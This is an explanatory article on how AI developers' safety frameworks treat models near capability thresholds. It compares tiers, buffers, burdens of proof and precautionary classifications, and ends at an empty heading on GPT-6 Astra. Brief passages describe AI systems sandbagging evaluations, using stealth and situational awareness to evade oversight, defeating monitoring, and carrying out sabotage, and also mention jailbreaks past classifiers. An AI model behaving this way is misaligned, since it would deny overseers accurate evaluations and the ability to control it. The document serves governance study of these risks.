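# How AI Safety Frameworks Treat Models That Fall Between Capability Tiers

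## What do capability-threshold frameworks define, and where do they leave gaps?

A safety framework is an AI developer's public policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Most frameworks cover a few very large dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out serious cyberattacks. The developer describes each dangerous capability in advance, tests new models for it, and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. This description is called a capability threshold. A tier is the range between two neighbouring thresholds, together with the safeguards that apply in it. A domain is an area of risk that the developer rates separately, such as biology or cybersecurity.

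Developers tie safeguards to capability because safeguards are costly and weak models hardly need them. A model that knows little about pathogens can do little harm with that knowledge, even with poor safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the limitations of its models had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. A capability threshold marks the point at which a model's limitations no longer justify that confidence.

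METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that year. The idea spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments; four more signed later. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework stating the point at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that point. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, nine of which included capability thresholds. At about that time, METR's running list, *Frontier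 AI Safety Policies*, still showed six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

### From threat model to safeguard

OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons show how the parts fit together. They start from a threat model, an account of how the harm would occur. In this one, small non-state groups that now lack the expertise to attack with known biological or chemical agents get it from a model, which makes such attacks more likely and more frequent. From this, OpenAI derives a threshold called High. A model reaches High when it can give novices, meaning people with only a basic technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual means compared with what the same people could do with the tools available in 2021.

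OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. The biology questions follow five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score it treats as a sign, but not proof, that the model has reached the capability. Slower studies can follow, such as laboratory trials or probing by outside experts.

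How well a test measures a model's full ability depends on elicitation, the work testers do to bring that ability out. OpenAI gives the model its best software tools and tests a version that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

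The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. If the model is rated High, OpenAI must meet a set security standard for protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also have working safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do, or restricting access to people it trusts.

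### The three main schemes

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates an unprecedented new route. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and while it is still in development if it reaches Critical.

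Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and determines the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It also uses alert thresholds to identify when a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment.

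Anthropic's terms have shifted the most. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) at first labelled both models and safeguards. In October 2024 the company limited them to safeguards and drew up a separate list of the capability thresholds that require them. ASL-3, for example, includes automated filters against dangerous exchanges and security controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term ASL only for protections for existing models. For future capabilities, Anthropic now prefers that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is low, by whatever means it likes. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds therefore triggers fewer fixed duties than crossing OpenAI's High threshold.

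Similar-sounding thresholds can also require different levels of capability. The misuse thresholds all concern uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, but developers assume different resources. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model may provide much more uplift over a 2021 search engine than over a good 2023 chatbot, so two developers could test the same model and correctly reach different conclusions about whether it crosses their thresholds.

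### The judgment between a score and a threshold

A capability threshold describes what a model could do in the real world, but the evidence that a model has reached it is mostly test scores. For example, a model provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance" only if novices would get further towards building a weapon with it than without it. Nobody can run that experiment in full. OpenAI can measure how many questions the model answers correctly and how experts rate its advice, but somebody then has to decide what those results imply about novices and how much help is "meaningful".

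Developers acknowledge that their frameworks don't fully specify how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI bases its determinations on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic writes that it cannot specify in detail in advance which evaluations will settle the question. An April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the document said almost nothing about the tests themselves, so readers had to consult the system cards, the reports OpenAI issues with its models. That is slightly harsh, since the framework describes the kinds of test OpenAI uses and gives an example. But it gives no cutoff scores, and a borderline model would be hard to classify without them.

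Even when a threshold is worded concretely, a developer may have to infer whether a model meets it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is among the most concrete. One way to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, and in expert-led trials it had broken through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence, but two systems are not "many", so OpenAI had to infer the rest. Less than four weeks earlier, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said only that it could not rule the capability out.

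A developer could try to remove the need for judgment by defining the threshold as a score. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Comparing a model's score with the threshold is simple, but someone must first judge which benchmark represents the danger and which score is too high, and that judgment may be wrong. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks or trigger too early and that its most accurate tests changed too often. It instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

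Some thresholds depend mainly on evidence about the pace of AI development rather than on tests of the model. One of Google DeepMind's levels for AI research is met when the company has used a model to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially from its historical rate, so the evidence lies largely in the company's own pace of work. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can likewise depend on whether AI progress has doubled in speed and whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. That requires an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI help, which no benchmark provides. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

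### Kinds of gap

Judgment matters more when a model lands near a capability threshold or poses dangers that no threshold covers, and both happen often. The table groups the ways a model can fail to fit the tiers.

| Kind of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| The model is below a line but close to it | OpenAI found deep research, without its safeguards, to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as METR records |
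| The evidence is too weak to place the model | OpenAI on Astra's cyber capability in early August 2026 |
| Tests in one domain disagree | A hypothetical case: a model passes the indicative threshold on biology questions, but a laboratory study finds little uplift |
| The model is at different levels in different domains | Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its AI research threshold, while it keeps ASL-3 protections against biological misuse |
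| The danger arises only from a combination | Hacking skill together with long unsupervised work could let a model defeat the monitoring on which OpenAI relies |
| The capability belongs to no listed domain | Persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025 |
| The next tier is undefined | OpenAI described Critical capabilities without specifying the safeguards for them |

Better tests would help when a model is close to a threshold, when evidence is weak, and with at least some of the disagreements, but not when a danger has no threshold. Some of these omissions are deliberate. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI believes persuasion does not meet these criteria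 and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on its legal obligations, does cover the related risk of harmful manipulation.

Nuclear weapons are a more surprising omission, since nobody doubts that they are severe. OpenAI puts them in a Research Category, a list of capabilities that it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds, partly because it says nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A danger can thus be left out of the tiers because it is hard to measure, so its absence doesn't show that it is small. Developers also differ in which capabilities they list. Google DeepMind has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, and Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track.

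Because developers rate most domains separately, their ratings can miss a danger that arises from two moderate abilities combined. Google DeepMind addresses one such pair in a single level, which combines situational awareness (a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment) with stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). A model reaches this level when the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Doubt alone is therefore enough to place a model at this level, so the company has decided in advance how to treat weak evidence. This approach is sensible, but it covers only combinations that someone has already thought of.

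OpenAI set a default for the missing tier: it is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Anthropic had committed to defining the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. It dropped the commitment in March 2025, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". If Anthropic is right, no set of tiers will fit every model, and developers should expect to encounter models between tiers regularly.

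## What do the published frameworks say about a model close to a threshold?

If models will regularly land between tiers, a safety framework should specify how the developer handles them. All three main frameworks address this, but none has a complete rule. Google DeepMind sets a warning line below its most serious thresholds. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards early. Anthropic previously had to show that each model was well short of every threshold, but now mostly has to explain its reasoning.

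These frameworks change often. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and still listed the last, version 3.4, as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite had already begun. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds to classify its model Astra.

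### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model in full before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. A model can therefore move closer to a threshold without a new full assessment.

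The company assesses a model mainly with early warning evaluations. Each tests a specific threat the company has identified, and together they show how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a threshold of severe harm. Testers give the model suitable software tools and computing time to learn what people could build with it as well as what it can do alone.

In Google DeepMind's framework, an alert threshold sits below a critical level to give warning between full assessments. The company calls the gap between the two a safety buffer. Google DeepMind can base the alert threshold on test results, expert opinion or other information, and the framework gives no values for it.

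The faster models improve, the larger the buffer needs to be. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of about 80 on some test, and models gain ten points between assessments. An alert threshold of 75 would be too high, since a model could score 74 at one assessment without triggering the alert and reach 84 by the next. An alert threshold of 65 would work. If progress then doubled to twenty points between assessments, 65 would also be too high, because a model could go from 64 to 84. The company would have to lower the alert threshold or test more often, and the framework provides for both.

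When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates how close it is to the critical level and what risk it poses, with help from experts as needed. The company uses the findings to develop a response plan. Most plans will centre on the framework's usual safeguards. But if the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold, which presumably means raising it, since the model has just reached it. There is a good reason to allow this, because a threshold that harmless models trigger is badly set. However, a company under commercial pressure can also respond to an alert by raising the threshold, and the framework sets no standard of evidence for doing so.

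A model that reaches an alert threshold must be investigated, but the alert does not by itself block its release. The company deems a model's risk acceptable if the assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the framework's capability levels. This can include a model between an alert threshold and the critical level, in which case any extra safeguards depend on the response plan.

Under its framework, Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment when it gives a model to, say, a few trusted testers, provided that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level. The company then doesn't need to settle whether the model has reached that level, because the answer wouldn't change the decision. This only helps when the release is low-risk, and the hard cases are usually public releases.

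The caution needed in testing also depends on the domain. Google DeepMind says its evaluations must be conservative because outsiders may put much more effort into drawing dangerous abilities out of a model than the company puts into testing it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does, so it can rely partly on its own pace of work.

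### Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's new Tracked Capability Levels should help it notice less extreme risks sooner, according to Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a company post updated in April 2026. Only two of the framework's four domains have such a level.

| Domain | Tracked level | Critical levels | Recommended security at the critical levels |
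|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | One | 2+ |
| Cybersecurity | No | One | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No | One, exploratory | 2+ |
| AI research and misalignment | Yes, for stealth and situational awareness | Two: acceleration and full automation of research | 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation |

A model that reaches the tracked level for weapons goes through much the same process as one at the critical level. The company develops safeguards, tests how well they hold up, and assesses the remaining risk. An internal governance body must find this risk acceptable before the company releases the model, and the company may revise the assessment afterwards in light of new information. At a critical level, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it aims to inform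 governments if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Only critical levels have a recommended level of security for the model's weights. At a tracked level, the company just has to judge that its security is adequate.

The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness calls for periodic assessments of the risk that the model will act against its developers' intentions, including in high-risk uses inside the company. Google DeepMind can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it concludes that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. A model capable of evading oversight could therefore still pass if the company finds no inclination to do so.

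For weapons, the tracked and critical levels differ in the size of the harm, not in how sure the company is about the model. The tracked levels are therefore not a tier for models that have almost reached a critical level. A company that is unsure whether a model's help could lead to severe harm still has to decide which level applies.

The tracked level makes a wrong decision less serious. If Google DeepMind mistakenly places a model just below the critical level for weapons, the model will probably still be at the tracked level, where it needs safeguards and an approved risk assessment before release. In cybersecurity, the same mistake could leave the model with whatever measures the response plan includes. A model can also fall close to one of the new tracked levels. The early warning evaluations measure how close it is, but the framework defines alert thresholds only for the critical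 levels.

Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ falls between two levels of security. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale from 1 to 5. Google DeepMind starts from RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include background checks on staff with sensitive access, checks of training data for tampering, and a team that hunts for intruders around the clock. In cybersecurity, the company argues that the harm to innovation from stronger security would probably outweigh the benefit, since automated defences could limit the damage if someone stole the model. Google DeepMind applies level 2+ to models that have reached a critical capability level, rather than to models whose capability is uncertain. Still, it shows that a developer can create an intermediate level of safeguards when neither neighbouring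 level fits, and a similar step might suit a model whose capability is uncertain.

### OpenAI's early work on safeguards

If a model stays below the indicative thresholds on the automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action, though it doesn't have to. If a model passes an indicative threshold, OpenAI lists two suitable responses: the group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or it can order a deeper study. The framework doesn't specify what evidence from that study would be enough to clear the model.

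OpenAI's framework has no numerical buffer. OpenAI says it allows for tests that understate a model's ability, but it doesn't explain how. It could, for example, set the indicative thresholds low or add a margin to each score, and the two methods might put a borderline model in different tiers.

OpenAI is more specific about sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. Under its framework, testers could either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. For example, if they suspected that a model that scored 60 could have scored as high as 80, they would use 80. This rule resolves doubt about the evidence in favour of more protection, but OpenAI does not extend it to ordinary measurement error.

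OpenAI has two provisions for models approaching a threshold. The first applies to both High and Critical. If a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI will start work on the corresponding safeguards before making a formal determination. This helps because safeguards can take months to build. But if the Safety Advisory Group then finds that the model falls just short of High, this provision does not stop OpenAI from releasing it without the new safeguards.

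The second provision is stronger and applies only to the Critical threshold. It requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that already have. The framework doesn't specify who makes the forecast, how far ahead it should look or how likely the model must be to reach Critical. OpenAI's default halt on development, however, applies only to models that have already reached Critical.

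OpenAI's framework lists possible decisions, but none is for a model whose capability OpenAI cannot rule out. OpenAI described Astra this way in August 2026, when it tightened its controls on the model before deciding on a rating. This was not a breach, because the list isn't exhaustive, but it suggests that OpenAI found it needed a category it hadn't written down.

A borderline model is less of a problem once OpenAI has safeguards in place for the domain. OpenAI's framework covers a release only if it could plausibly reach a threshold and an existing safeguards report doesn't already address the risks. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across models, so it can often apply High safeguards to a borderline model with little extra work. Borderline cases are hardest when the first model approaches a threshold, because the safeguards may not exist yet.

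OpenAI has also reduced its number of tiers, while Google DeepMind has added to its own. Version 1 of OpenAI's framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Version 2 keeps only the top two. OpenAI said the lower ones had played no operational role. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the change, grants that one could call the lower levels non-functional but argues that they helped people think about capability on a scale from 0 for no danger to 4 for Critical. Someone could call a model a 2.8, for example, and readers would understand. That was a real benefit, but the lower labels would not have given OpenAI any additional duty towards a model just short of High. Google DeepMind's tracked levels matter more because they do come with duties.

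### Anthropic's move from distance to argument

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the buffer at a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Roughly, a model that passed its tests should still have been below the threshold after a sixfold increase. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

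Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the number with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also had to estimate informally how further training and research would affect the results. It had to repeat the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

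This rule covered borderline models more completely than any of the three current frameworks does. The developer bore the burden of proof, and the higher tier was the default in case of doubt. The weak point was the word "sufficiently". Anthropic had just dropped its only numerical measure of distance, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. Its staff therefore had to judge whether a model was far enough from the threshold.

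The current policy has no such general test. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it discusses whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and why. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are similarly dangerous. But the policy does not specify how confident Anthropic must be that a model is below a threshold, or what the company must do if it isn't confident. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

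Once a model has crossed a threshold, the burden of proof returns to the developer. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This standard is demanding, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it, and it does not help when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems works better when the evidence is uncertain. It covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act autonomously and conceal their actions. Such a system meets the threshold if it is "plausible" that it could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Most systems will therefore cross the threshold while the evidence is still weak. At first, the developer's safety argument can be simple and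 rely mostly on what the system is unable to do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need evidence about its monitoring, its internal restrictions and the system's tendency to deceive. Because the required evidence increases with the risk, it matters less whether a system is just above or just below the threshold. However, Anthropic doesn't say when the simple argument stops being enough.

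Anthropic can cross its threshold for automated AI research before any existing model meets it, because an expected doubling in the rate of AI progress counts as well as an observed one. Doubling means as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have produced in two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, and that a system card dated one day earlier stated that its newest model had not met it. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research.

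In July 2026, Anthropic also settled a borderline case for this threshold in advance. Under its ruling, steady AI progress that would have slowed dramatically without AI tools does not cross the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration. Anthropic also wrote that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. These would resemble Google DeepMind's tracked levels, but Anthropic has not added them.

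If a model is over this threshold and Anthropic heavily redacts the public Risk Report, it must have outsiders review the report. Anthropic also commits to delaying development if necessary when it has developed such a model or "will imminently develop" one, so being near the threshold is enough. But this commitment applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Doubt about its own model may therefore favour delay, but if it is unsure about its competitors, the commitment doesn't apply. Since a company usually knows much less about its competitors' models than about its own, doubt about competitors will probably decide most cases.

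### Outcomes and fixed scores

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. A model is Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned release. It is High if it gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable all of it. Meta does not release a High model externally until safeguards have reduced the risk to Moderate.

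Meta's High tier therefore covers models that go part of the way towards a catastrophic outcome, such as one that helps with most of the steps towards an attack but not the last. The framework defines a response for these models. Meta's staff still have to decide when uplift becomes "significant", so the uncertainty shifts to the boundary between Moderate and High. Because the tiers describe risk, which safeguards can reduce, a model can also move to a lower tier without becoming less capable.

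The *Risk Management Framework* that xAI published in August 2025 sets fixed numerical limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help that it should refuse. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. A model that answers 5.1% of the restricted queries fails to meet the first limit, while one that answers 4.9% meets it.

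The first limit is precise, but it measures how well the safeguards work and gives little information about what the model could do without them. A highly capable model would pass if it refused reliably, even though a weaker model that refused too seldom would fail. If someone found a new way around the refusals, or stole the weights and trained the refusals away, the score would no longer mean much. Passing a fixed limit therefore doesn't show that a model is far from a dangerous capability.

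Microsoft's and Amazon's 2025 frameworks are closer to the three main schemes. Microsoft uses benchmark results as leading indicators to decide which models need a deeper assessment, much as OpenAI does with its indicative thresholds. Amazon defines critical capability thresholds and commits not to deploy a model that exceeds one unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

### Moving back down

A developer may apply a higher tier's safeguards as a precaution and later learn that the model didn't need them. None of the three main frameworks sets out a procedure for this case. They do have provisions for relaxing safeguards, but mostly for reasons other than better evidence about the model.

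Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic may depart from the safeguards it described in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports the change. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

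The lack of a procedure for withdrawing precautions affects how developers initially classify models. A precaution is less burdensome if the developer can withdraw it once better evidence arrives. A developer that expects to be stuck with the precaution, or to be accused of backsliding for withdrawing it, has a reason to place a model in the lower tier when the evidence is unclear.

| Question | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
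|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a buffer? | Yes, alert thresholds below the critical levels, with no values given | No numerical buffer; work on safeguards starts early, and a forecast of Critical requires extra safeguards | No general buffer; the sabotage threshold applies as soon as sabotage is plausible |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Neither side in general; for stealth and situational awareness, the company must be able to rule out the danger | Neither side; the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence | Anthropic explains whether it believes it has crossed a threshold; past the threshold, the developer should make a strong argument for safety |
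| What is the default if unsure? | At an alert threshold, investigate and draw up a response plan | No fixed default; the group can order a deeper study | No fixed default; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| Can a model move back down? | No procedure for the rating; security can be weaker if comparable public models have less | No procedure for the rating; safeguards can be reduced if a rival's comparable model lacks them | No procedure for the rating; Anthropic must track and report noteworthy changes in safeguards |

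## What do developers do when they cannot rule a threshold out?

The frameworks leave most borderline cases to the developer's judgment, and since May 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all had to use it. Each tested a new model and could not show that it was below a threshold, so it applied stronger safeguards. This is a precautionary classification, in which the developer gives a model a higher tier's safeguards without establishing that the model belongs in that tier. The developer does not have a rule-out, which is a finding that the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the model has not reached the threshold.

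### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic worried mostly about biological weapons, and it ran a trial to measure directly how much the model helped people.

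According to the model's system card, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources. The other participants could also use Claude Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps. Anthropic then compared the average scores with and without a model.

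| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic put the acceptable limit at 2.8× and the point of significant additional risk at 5×, but did not say how to interpret values in between. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable limit, and every participant ran into critical failures. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

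That was reasonable, because the margin was thin. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of exactly 2.8×, and that difference is well within the reported error of 13 points on the control score. The trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could hardly have shown that a model was over the upper limit of 5×. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have reached it either.

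Anthropic had other reasons for concern. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tried before. Anthropic described its decision as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025).

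Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to apply the higher tier's safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It expected later models to come near the threshold, and it wanted the safeguards ready before they were necessary, with time to find their faults. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* presents this as erring on the side of caution. But the company's policy at the time also made the higher tier the default in case of doubt, so Anthropic had little choice once tests could not settle whether Opus 4 needed it.

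The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Slower monitoring looks for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, in case the classifiers missed any. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it hard to copy the weights unnoticed because they are so large.

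Anthropic said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to the lower level of protection. It does not appear to have announced a decision since, and newer models have made the question less pressing. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of the later Claude Mythos Preview, that model had probably crossed CB-1, the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

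### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. The company announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

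Anthropic had pointed to a clear jump in performance, whereas OpenAI argued that recent gains might each look minor in isolation but could together carry a model across the threshold. ChatGPT agent was only a little better than earlier models, but OpenAI had already judged those to be on the cusp of High. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before, since a developer that did so might never notice a crossing. However, it doesn't establish which model crosses the threshold, and it would also have supported classifying the previous model as High or waiting for the next one.

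The test results were mixed. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median score of 19 PhD scientists, which was 42%. On a test of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that rarely appears in papers, it beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert but not the experts' consensus answers. OpenAI also had seven specialists spend three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse requests. They saw the most potential for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model's errors could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The best evidence of uplift therefore concerned people who knew more than the novices in OpenAI's definition, although the specialists also worried about a resourceful, persistent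 novice.

Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that OpenAI activated safeguards that included training the model to refuse suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. One OpenAI employee said publicly that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI said in 2026 that it had described its preparations for the biology threshold in June 2025, a month before the launch.

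Outside reactions differed. *Risky Business*, from the biosecurity and nuclear security organisation NTI, recommended that other developers follow OpenAI's example and be willing to classify a model without definitive evidence. A critique titled *ChatGPT Agent* focused on security, since a High rating also requires OpenAI to protect the model's weights. It criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to meet that security standard, and considered the standard too vague for outsiders to check such a claim. The two views are compatible, because OpenAI may have been right to choose the higher tier even if outsiders could not verify that it met the security standard.

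OpenAI applied the same classification to its next flagship, GPT-5, without having resolved its doubt about the earlier model. In the system card, the company treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry and repeated almost word for word that it lacked definitive evidence.

### Gemini 2.5, 2025

Google publishes Google DeepMind's assessments alongside its Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to reach an alert threshold for cybersecurity. This threshold sits below a Critical Capability Level and serves as a warning. Google responded by deploying safeguards and testing more often, and found that the model had not reached the critical level. The alert threshold served its purpose here because Google could investigate and still reach a clear answer.

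Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025, was harder to classify. It works on several lines of reasoning in parallel, and it was so much more capable than earlier versions that Google tested it in full again. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had also reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The critical level then covered models that could significantly assist a "low-resourced actor", substantially increasing that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google found that the model provided uplift at some stages of some routes to harm but left gaps at others. In the table entry for whether the model had reached the critical level, Google wrote that more evaluation was needed.

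Meanwhile, Google added filters against dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and penalties for abusive accounts. It also wrote an internal safety case for these measures. The model's weights already had the security that the framework recommended for models at the critical level, so confirming that the model had reached that level would not have changed the recommended security.

In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that the company had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, but that later analysis had confirmed it had not. In between, Google DeepMind (2025) had narrowed its definitions to focus on the most critical threats. The new CBRN definition required additional expected harm "at severe scale" in specific scenarios. Google did not make clear which definition it had used to clear Deep Think,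 so it is hard to tell how much the evidence had changed and how much the threshold had.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

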